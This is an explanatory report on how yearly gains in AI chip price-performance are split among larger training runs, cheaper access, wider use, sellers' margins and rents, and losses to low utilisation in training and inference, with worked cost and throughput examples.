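# Where gains in AI hardware price-performance go

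## What a hardware gain is and what it can be spent on

Hardware price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on chips for training and running AI models bought about 49% more performance each year. A company can use such a gain to build more capable models, serve more people, or do the same work for less money. It can also waste the gain, or the chip seller can keep it by charging more. Forecasters often infer AI capability from computing power, and some laws set duties by the amount of computation used to develop a model, so where the gain goes affects both the forecasts and which models the laws cover.

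### Chips, operations and tokens

An AI chip is a processor that does very many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for video games. Nvidia is the main seller of GPUs, while Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. The calculations are mostly additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Each one is called a FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H800, a variant of its widely used H100, has a rated peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or nearly a thousand trillion operations per second. "Compute" means the amount of computation used, measured in FLOP or chip-hours.

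A chip's rated peak depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the figure above for 16-bit numbers and about 1.5 times as much for 8-bit numbers on the same hardware. A chip can therefore look faster because its users have accepted less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI adjusts for this in its 49% figure by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format.

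AI companies use chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. A language model's training data is text cut into tokens, pieces that are often part of a word. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, a standard rule of thumb that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also uses. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Companies generally bill for it by the token, and its cost recurs with every request.

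The final training run, which produces the released model, is only part of the cost of developing it. Companies also pay for experiments, generating training data, and models they never release. The compute used for all of this, including final training runs, is called research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went to final training runs.

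No chip does useful work at its rated peak for long, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and jobs crash and restart. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful work. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training and less for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) points out that the vendor defines the rated speed. If a new chip has twice the rated speed of the old one but does the same work per second, utilisation halves.

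### Four factors

These terms fit together in one identity:

useful compute for a purpose = dollars spent × operations per dollar × fraction delivered as useful work × share assigned to that purpose

A company might use its compute for a final training run, a round of experiments or a month of answers to customers. Price-performance affects how many operations each dollar buys. Strictly, it measures speed per dollar, and the number of operations also depends on how many hours the chip runs, but the two grow at the same rate if chips last equally long. Utilisation is the fraction of those operations that the chip delivers. Managers decide what share of compute goes to each purpose, and outsiders seldom see that share. Anthropic's filing to go public was an exception. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the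 first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has quadrupled annually and OpenAI's has tripled. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as many operations every year, and utilisation and shares stay constant, compute for any given purpose grows about sixfold a year at Anthropic (4 × 1.49) and about 4.5-fold at OpenAI. If Anthropic halved the share going to final training runs in one year, compute for those runs would only about triple that year.

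Growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale, so we can calculate how much each factor contributes. Spending accounts for nearly four fifths of Anthropic's sixfold growth, and better hardware for a little over one fifth. This split is rough because You counts spending on compute and infrastructure of every kind, whereas the 49% refers to the purchase price of chips. Still, the compute available to the companies that spend most has grown mainly because they pay for more of it.

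### From FLOP to dollars

Outsiders can often estimate how many operations a training run took, but rarely what it cost. Denain and Wu convert one into the other with a formula that uses three of the quantities above:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The bracketed term is the useful work one chip does in an hour, where 3,600 is the number of seconds. Dividing the run's FLOP by this term gives the chip-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rental price gives the cost. Denain and Wu use prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H800s, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, takes 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The cost is $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $56 million at 15% and $3.00. The same amount of computation can therefore differ in cost almost fivefold under ordinary assumptions, and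 a budget inferred from a FLOP count, or a FLOP count inferred from a budget, is just as uncertain.

### What $100 million buys

A company with $100 million for compute could rent 50 million chip-hours at $2 each. At 25% utilisation, those hours would provide about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP of useful work. If new chips a year later do 49% more work for the same hourly price, the same money would buy 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

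The company can train a run 1.49 times as large. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that could mean a model with 22% more parameters that reads 22% more text, since 1.22 × 1.22 is about 1.49. It does not mean a model that is 49% better. Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error, or loss, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. More parameters and more text shrink the last two terms, by less and less each time, and E stays whatever the company spends.

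Or it can repeat last year's run for about $67 million ($100 million ÷ 1.49) and have $33 million left over. A rival with only $67 million can now also afford that run. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect, meaning that a given level of performance takes less investment over time. They call the larger run on an unchanged budget the performance effect. Because both effects come from the same improvement, they conclude that big spenders can stay ahead even as their older capabilities spread to everyone else, unless performance hits a ceiling.

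If the company uses the $100 million to serve customers, it can answer 1.49 times as many of the same kind of request as before. It can also lose the gain to overhead, meaning computation or money that adds nothing to what the user gets. A fall in utilisation from 25% to just under 17% would cancel the whole 49% gain. Utilisation on a new generation of chips could well be low until engineers have adapted their software to it.

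The seller can also take the gain. If the rental price had risen from $2.00 to $2.98 along with the speed, the company would have gained nothing, and the chip maker or the cloud provider would have kept the difference. Epoch AI calculates the 49% from the prices that buyers paid, which include Nvidia's profit margin, so the figure measures what remains for customers after Nvidia has taken its share. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, so the figure leaves out any margin they add when they rent those chips out.

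### Better methods and effective compute

The identity gives the number of useful operations, but the performance a company gets from them also depends on its methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure the combined effect of better chips and better methods as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If the company in the example trains its 1.49-times-larger run with a method that needs half the compute of the old one, its effective compute rises 2.98-fold.

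*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, combining a 300,000-fold rise in physical compute with a 25-fold gain from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues build effective compute into the scaling law by treating a better method as if it had enlarged the model and its training data.

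Effective compute is harder to measure than physical compute because it depends on a chosen measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines it as the increase in training compute that would have been needed to match a given performance without any algorithmic improvement, so the answer can vary with the performance chosen. It can also vary with scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical case of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a tiny model and cuts it tenfold for a gigantic one, which no single multiplier can express. *GATE* also cautions that algorithmic progress may do more to lower the cost of what AI can already do than to extend what it can do, and effective compute does not separate these two effects. In the example, the $67 million repeat corresponds to the first effect and the larger run to the second.

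### Why the destinations overlap

The 49% gain can't be divided into separate shares for capability, lower prices and wider use, because a lower price is a rate, in dollars per request or per token, while wider use is a quantity. Suppose the company passes the whole gain on to customers, so that the price of a request falls by a third, and they respond by sending 1.49 times as many requests. The company's bill is still $100 million. The same gain has produced both cheaper answers and wider use, so adding the two would count it twice. If customers send twice as many requests, the bill rises to $134 million, and the extra money has to come from revenue, investors or the research budget.

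Use and research are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model must produce attempts before anyone can score them, and models also write some of the data used to train later ones. AI systems also increasingly do research themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that AI companies might disclose, one of which is how they allocate compute. The company estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It is unclear how much of that was inference. But an engineer who asks a model to design an experiment is using it much as a customer would, and the company will probably record that use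 as research in its accounts.

### Jevons and Wirth

An older argument about coal gives reason to doubt that anyone will simply save the $33 million. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more efficiently raises the total amount burned, because the savings feed further economic expansion. He called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas" (quoted in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, 2014). For AI, this would mean that buyers spend more when each dollar buys more operations, and how much more depends on how strongly they respond to price.

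The Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in 1995 that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. He blamed fast hardware, which made bloated programs tolerable, and customers who could not tell essential features from optional ones. If AI software followed the same pattern, the company in the example could buy chips 1.49 times as fast and its users would still wait as long for an answer of the same quality.

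## How much more computation a dollar buys

The 49% annual gain is an average over three years and two dozen chips. The computation a dollar bought hardly changed from early 2023 to mid-2024, then almost doubled within a year. A buyer's gain also depends on the work, because chips have improved more at running AI agents than in rated speed. Sellers can reduce the gain by raising prices, as the owners of rented chips did in 2026.

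### Chips that companies actually bought

Epoch AI works from its own estimates of quarterly sales for 24 AI chips, designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter it divides the combined speed of all the chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

A chip that took half of a quarter's spending counts for half of that quarter's average. An H100 has the same rated speed as the H800, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by 16 to adjust for number length gives a score of about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At 8 bits, the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the score stays the same. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, a dollar buys about 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second.

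Most of these chips have no list price. Epoch AI estimates each chip's price from reported deals, executives' statements and order values, and converts all spending to 2025 dollars. It uses the same price in every year for each chip except the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

The average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025. Growth between those two end points was about 40% a year. Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to all 12 quarters and gets 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

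Growth across the 12 points was very uneven. Computation per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and its close relative the H200 accounted for 70% of tracked spending. By the end of 2025 they accounted for 1%, and two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79%. The H100 itself became only 25% better value in almost three years, and part of that is inflation. Buyers get most of the gain by replacing old chips with new ones, so it arrives in steps that follow Nvidia's releases. The next step had hardly begun in mid-2026. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognised no sales of its newer Rubin chips by the end of July.

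US export rules account for a small part of the jump. To comply with them, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H20, which Epoch AI describes as a heavily downgraded variant. It delivered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $12 billion on it in 2024, a tenth of tracked spending, and much less in 2025, when the US banned its sale. Without the H20, average performance per dollar would have risen 82% from 2024 to 2025 instead of 91%.

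### Longer trends

In an older estimate covering 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, a gain of roughly a third each year. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.1 years. The estimate counts each model once, regardless of sales, and measures speed using 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a public chart based on Epoch AI's data, also uses 32-bit speed and purchase prices, and excludes electricity and cooling. AI developers now mostly use shorter numbers, and chip designers have put much of their effort into speeding up calculations with them, so a 32-bit series misses part of the progress.

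Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still uses the slower trend. It gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and treats Blackwell as a continuation of that pattern. This works out at 32% a year, just below the 36% to 66% interval for chips actually bought. One reason for the gap is that the newer series starts in a flat stretch and ends just after a jump. But a comparison of flagship chips over a longer period also gives a high figure. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as fast by Epoch AI's measure. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or a gain of about 49% a year over nine years.

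The growth rate also depends on the number format. The GB300 does 1.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the GB200, but its 8-bit speed is about the same. Epoch AI's measure gives the GB300 full credit for its 4-bit speed, which is much more useful for serving models than for training them. If we count the GB300 at its 8-bit speed and fit the same trend to the same quarterly figures, estimated growth falls from 49% to about 40% a year. For a developer that trains at 8 or 16 bits, 40% is probably the better estimate.

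Users have also gained from shorter number formats, which the 49% figure excludes by design. A company that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic got about twice as many operations from the same chip. Epoch AI judges that developers had used up most of these easy gains by 2025. The usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little room to shrink further.

### Which chip, which price and which speed

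At the end of 2025, the best value on Epoch AI's list was Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.5 times what the average purchase provided. Most of the money went to Nvidia, whose chips cost more for the same speed, so a forecaster who uses the figure for the best chip will overestimate how much computation the industry gets per dollar.

Epoch AI's prices cover the chip and the card or module that carries it. A working system also needs servers, network equipment, cooling, power and a building. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the full hourly cost of owning and running each chip, and it has measured how fast the chips serve a large model. Its *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the cost at $2.21 an hour for a GB200 and $2.65 for a GB300. The two chips are from the same generation and both are available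 in racks of 72, but the gain from one to the other varies widely with the measure.

| Measure | GB300 relative to GB200 |
|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4 bits | 1.50 |
| Memory capacity | 1.54 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.00 |
| Rated performance per dollar of chip price | 1.32 |
| Rated 4-bit performance per dollar of full hourly cost | 1.25 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar of full hourly cost | 0.83 |
| Measured performance per dollar, best case | 2.31 |

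Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from its memory each second. A company whose work depended only on bandwidth would get 17% less for its money from the newer chip. But in SemiAnalysis's tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the newer chip did up to 2.31 times as much work per dollar, far more than its speed or bandwidth can explain. The cause was memory capacity, which limits how operators can split a large model across many chips. The newer GB300 rack had enough memory for a wider layout that the older GB200 rack could not run.

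The 2.31 figure is the best result across operating conditions, so a typical customer would gain less. It still shows that two chips can differ far more in practice than on their specification sheets, even before counting what every chip loses between its rated speed and useful work.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Memory matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and call a model at each one. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could support rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of 8-bit computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

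The reason lies in how a model produces text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes this process for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process all the input tokens at once and cache intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so its speed depends on FLOP/s.

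The chips then generate the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. For each new token, the rack must read the whole model from memory, about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. This takes 0.87 milliseconds at the rack's combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for one token takes little time by comparison, so the calculating units are idle much of the time. Processing many users' requests together helps because they can all share one read of the model.

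But each user also has a cache, which the chips must read for each token too. The cache grows in proportion to the text. It takes up about 280 megabytes for an input of 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, a length an agent could plausibly reach by reading files and tool output. Longer conversations therefore use more memory bandwidth and capacity. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the estimate drops to 500 million.

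In that May 2026 analysis, however, Epoch AI found that capacity for long and short requests was growing at about the same rate, 3.4-fold a year. Bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold, but Epoch AI expected arithmetic to be the limit in the long run. The later figures probably differ because the May model processes the full input again for each request. Agents mostly resend the same conversation with a little added, as SemiAnalysis notes in describing its benchmark for agent workloads. An operator that has kept the cache can therefore skip most of the prefill, which leaves mainly decoding, plus storing large caches and moving them between chips. For this reason, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* adds memory and communication between chips to FLOP/s in an index of how well chips serve models.

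The difference was even larger in a benchmark reported by the news site Forkast. At a set speed of 20 tokens per second, a GB300 rack supported about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Nvidia's H200. This is a single test of performance per unit of power, and the result can't be converted directly into a gain per dollar. Still, the GB300's rated performance per dollar is only 2.3 times that of the H100 and H200, so a company that bought Blackwell chips to run agents has probably gained much more than that, though the extra gain doesn't extend to large training runs.

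### Who keeps the gain

Nvidia reports a gross margin of 75%, according to Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of production. The same article puts the gross profit on one B200, another Blackwell chip, at about $28,500. These figures imply a price of about $38,000 and a production cost of about $9,500. If Nvidia sold the chip at cost, a dollar would buy four times as much computation.

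A high margin does not by itself slow the growth of price-performance. As long as the margin stays at 75%, the price is four times the cost, so any percentage fall in cost lowers the price by the same percentage. The margin affects the growth rate only when it changes. A cut from 75% to 70%, for example, would give buyers a one-time gain of 20% in computation per dollar.

In 2025, sellers seem to have cut the price of compute by more than their production costs fell. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Buyers paid about $120 billion and $196 billion for the chips in the price-performance series, so components rose from 18% of the purchase price to 27%. Per unit of compute, component costs fell by about 24% and prices by 48%. The comparison is rough, because the purchase figures also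 include Chinese chips and because companies buy components some time before they sell the finished chips. But the difference is large enough that buyers probably got most of the gain that year.

Memory makers took a growing part of what was left. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, and accounted for roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in component spending. Part of the increase came from putting more memory on each chip, as with the GB300, so the larger share does not prove that the price per gigabyte rose. But supply was very tight. Almost all of this memory comes from three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and demand from AI pushed up memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles in 2025. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) still treated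 high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware. As long as it remains the bottleneck, its makers are well placed to charge more.

Google and Amazon avoid paying Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. According to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much computation as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, and a dollar spent on Amazon's Trainium2 bought 1.9 times as much. But these figures compare Nvidia's selling prices with Google's and Amazon's procurement costs, and Epoch AI warns that this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer. If Google sold the v6e at a gross margin of 60%, well below Nvidia's, its advantage over the GB300 would disappear.

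This bookkeeping could also affect the trend. Moving a tenth of the industry's spending from GB300s to v6e chips would raise average performance per dollar by about 15%, even if cloud customers paid the same rent as before. Google's chips are gaining ground. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces them, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling the chips to other companies, which should eventually provide real market prices.

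Many AI developers rent chips instead of buying them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% in 2026 as of May, and names the two companies' demand as the most likely cause. A developer that kept renting the same chips would have got 23% less computation for each dollar. If it had switched to chips with 49% better price-performance, and rents for those had risen by the same proportion, it would have got about 15% more. In logarithmic terms, the chips' owners would have kept two thirds of the improvement.

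Anthropic's contract with xAI is consistent with this. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the full $15 billion covered Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The actual rate must be lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. The purchase-price series doesn't include any of this because it ends in 2025 and leaves out rents.

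### How much of the growth is money

The same quarterly table shows how much of the growth in AI compute came from better hardware and how much from higher spending. Multiplying each year's spending by that year's average performance per dollar gives the amount of compute bought.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | 38.9 | 120.3 | 196.0 |
| Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.08 |
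| Compute bought (product of the two) | 34 | 131 | 407 |

From 2024 to 2025, spending rose 1.63-fold and performance per dollar rose 1.91-fold, so the amount of compute bought rose 3.1-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for ln 1.63 ÷ ln 3.1, or about 43%, of that growth, and performance per dollar accounts for the other 57%.

Epoch AI, which counts compute in H100-equivalents, estimates that new compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, compared with 3.1-fold in the table. The difference is probably due to the table's use of the GB300's 4-bit speed. Counting only that chip differently, at its 8-bit speed, lowers the table's growth to 2.7-fold. It also brings the total for chips sold from 2023 to 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025. With this lower count, spending and hardware each account for about half of the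 growth.

2025 was an unusually good year for hardware. From 2023 to 2024, spending tripled while performance per dollar rose only 23%, so spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in computation. From 2023 to 2025, it accounted for about two thirds. The 2025 split reflects one change of chip generation and doesn't establish a lasting pattern.

More recent data are consistent with higher spending contributing more than better hardware to the growth in computing power. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may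 reflect a lull between chip generations. If the computation a dollar buys rises by 40% to 49% a year, 2.5-fold growth requires spending to rise by about 70% to 80% a year. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year.

The total stock of AI compute has grown faster than these additions, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because it started small. Not all of this stock is running, because chips take time to install. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

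OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's, so its share of the total rose. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, so they can keep outgrowing the industry for a while. Once their share stops rising, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. If a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, the industry would have to increase its spending about 2.7-fold a year to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and considers such increases feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

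## What is lost between rated speed and useful work

Nvidia checked 608 of its own training jobs in 2025 and found that they used, on average, a quarter of their chips' rated speed. Chips that serve customers can use an even smaller share, because many sit idle between requests. These losses reduce how much useful compute a dollar buys, but they slow the yearly growth in that amount only if they keep getting worse. In training and serving, they seem to rise and fall with each chip generation rather than steadily worsen. The trend is harder to judge for the tokens that agents consume.

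### Inside a training run

A rated speed assumes that the chip runs at its top clock frequency with every calculating unit busy. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, had an H100 only multiply very large matrices, which is close to ideal work for it. Power and temperature limits held the clock to an average of 1,352 megahertz, against the 1,830 behind the rated speed. That alone reduces the achievable speed to about a quarter below the rated speed. The chip also splits matrices into tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros, which typically adds 2% to 5% of unnecessary operations for large matrices.

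A real training run also spends time moving data. Many frontier models now use mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. The experts sit on different chips, so at every layer the chips have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Nvidia explains in a post about training such models on the GB300 that the design cuts the arithmetic per token, so communication increasingly limits training speed. Once the transfers take longer than the arithmetic the chips can do during them, adding chips no longer speeds up the run.

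A research group at Nvidia ran the 608 jobs on H100s in August and September 2025. Utilisation averaged 25% overall, 35% for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, and 14% for the largest jobs, on 5,888 GPUs. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a review of several internal clusters, where training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks. They consider 35% to 50% healthy. The overall averages of 25% and 20% fall within the range of 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume when they convert FLOP into dollars.

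Some of the loss came from mistakes. A team training a robot model on 256 GPUs had left a debugging option on, and utilisation rose 2.5-fold when they removed it. A counting error hid another job's low utilisation. Its software counted about three times as many operations as the model needed, so the job seemed to reach 54%, one of the highest figures in the fleet, when the correct figure was 18%. At the time, only about a fifth of the workloads on these clusters reported their utilisation.

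Crashes and restarts reduce useful work further, because these percentages cover only the time a job spends in its training loop. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95% to 97% of its time training. It was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine times a day if each server held eight GPUs, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days but trained more than 90% of the time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). A job with 35% utilisation would deliver about 34% of its rated speed if it trained 96% of the time, and 32% if it trained 90% of the time.

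### Waiting for the longest attempt

Reinforcement learning also loses GPU time waiting for the model's slowest attempts at tasks. Training proceeds in rounds, and these attempts took up 50% to 76% of each round's time in the workloads that *TAILROLL* (2026) measured, and over 70% in those that *ROSE* (2026) measured. Most attempts end quickly, but a few take a long time, and in the simplest arrangement no GPU can start updating the model until the last one finishes.

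*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss. In a task that required the model to write database queries, 99% of attempts finished within 36 seconds on eight H200s, but the slowest took 157 seconds. Across two tasks, each run on two hardware setups, idle GPUs wasted 13% to 30% of all GPU-hours. GPUs still working on the last few attempts wasted another 3% to 10%, because chips are inefficient when they generate text for only a few requests at a time. Overall, the systems reached 57% to 83% of the best throughput possible on the same hardware. Even that best throughput is well below rated speed, so these losses come on top of the ordinary ones.

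Waiting for the last few attempts to finish can waste even more time. In the traces reported in *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer of 256 attempts took up 30% to 80% of the time spent producing attempts, leaving at least half of the 16 GPUs idle.

Developers can recover much of this loss. Jacob and colleagues built a system that starts training on finished attempts while others are still running, and moves the stragglers onto fewer GPUs. It ran up to 1.36 times as fast and reached 77% to 97% of the best possible throughput. Other systems keep GPUs busier by letting them produce attempts with a slightly outdated version of the model, but this can make training unstable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used this method on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. Large developers therefore probably lose less time to waiting than the small test clusters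 in these studies did.

### Chips on standby

Customers' requests arrive in bursts. Operators who promise fast answers keep enough chips ready for the peak, so average use is low, as *Valve* (2026) explains.

The loss is greatest for rarely used models. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, tracked about 4,000 H20 chips that the Chinese company Ant Group had assigned to about 1,000 such models. Around 3,000 of the chips received no customer requests. Ant kept the models on them loaded for later tests, or in case it had to go back to an older version. Another 1,100 chips served models with some traffic. Releasing these chips whenever a model went a minute without a request would have freed 48% of their time.

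Not all of that time is usable, because the next customer should not have to wait long. Shi and colleagues estimate that, under a single rule for all models, Ant could lend at most 38% of the active chips' time to other work, and only if a model can be back in service within seconds. If restarting takes four minutes, as it can when the chips reload everything from disk, the share falls to 8% or less.

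These models were chosen for their low traffic, so the figures are weak evidence about a popular chatbot, where the bursts of many users partly cancel out. Memory use provides indirect evidence of spare capacity elsewhere. *Harvest* (2026) cites average GPU memory use of 42% at ByteDance and 43% in a large cloud provider's inference cluster. But a chip can be busy with half its memory empty, so memory use is only a rough measure of wasted speed.

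### How one rack answers hundreds of users

Even a chip with plenty of requests falls short of its rated speed. Epoch AI's May 2026 model of inference shows why. It estimates how long a rack of 72 GB200s needs to serve Kimi K2.6 when each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Calculating and moving data can happen at the same time, so each stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

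time = max(arithmetic time, data-movement time)

Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Each of these parameters requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 64 billion operations, plus those for attention, the step that relates the token to the text before it. For B users, the arithmetic for reading the prompts (prefill) takes about B milliseconds. Moving the data takes only 0.9 + 0.0005B milliseconds, because the rack fetches the parameters once and applies them to every token of every prompt. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and the data movement less than one.

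When the rack writes the answers (decoding), data movement instead takes longer than arithmetic, because each output token needs a separate pass through the model, and each pass fetches all the parameters and every user's cache. For B users, moving the data for the whole answer takes 868 + 0.5B milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes at most 0.5B milliseconds. With 100 users, data movement takes 918 milliseconds and arithmetic takes at most 50, so the calculating units are idle about 95% of the time.

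Operators have three main ways to use this idle capacity. The simplest is batching, which spreads the 868 milliseconds for fetching parameters over many users. Each extra user adds half a millisecond, so going from 100 users to 870 raises the writing time from 918 to about 1,300 milliseconds, while the rack's output per second rises sixfold. Some companies charge more for a faster mode, and *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) attributes the higher price to smaller batches, which produce fewer tokens per chip-hour. Customers of this mode get faster responses in exchange for the lower utilisation.

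Chunked prefill fills the gaps that remain. The rack splits new prompts into pieces and processes them while it is writing answers to earlier ones. Reading needs mostly arithmetic and writing needs mostly data movement, so the two fit together well. For 870 users, Epoch AI's formulas give these times:

| Milliseconds for 870 users | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 870 | 1 |
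| Writing the answers | 435 | 1,303 |
| Both | 1,305 | 1,304 |

If the rack first read all the prompts and then wrote all the answers, it would need 870 + 1,303 = 2,173 milliseconds. Overlapping the two cuts this to about 1,305 milliseconds, which raises output by two thirds. At this point arithmetic and data movement are in balance, and adding more users no longer raises output. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the two balance at only 130 users, since attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. The overlap is also less complete for long inputs, because chips can't merge different users' attention calculations as easily as their other calculations.

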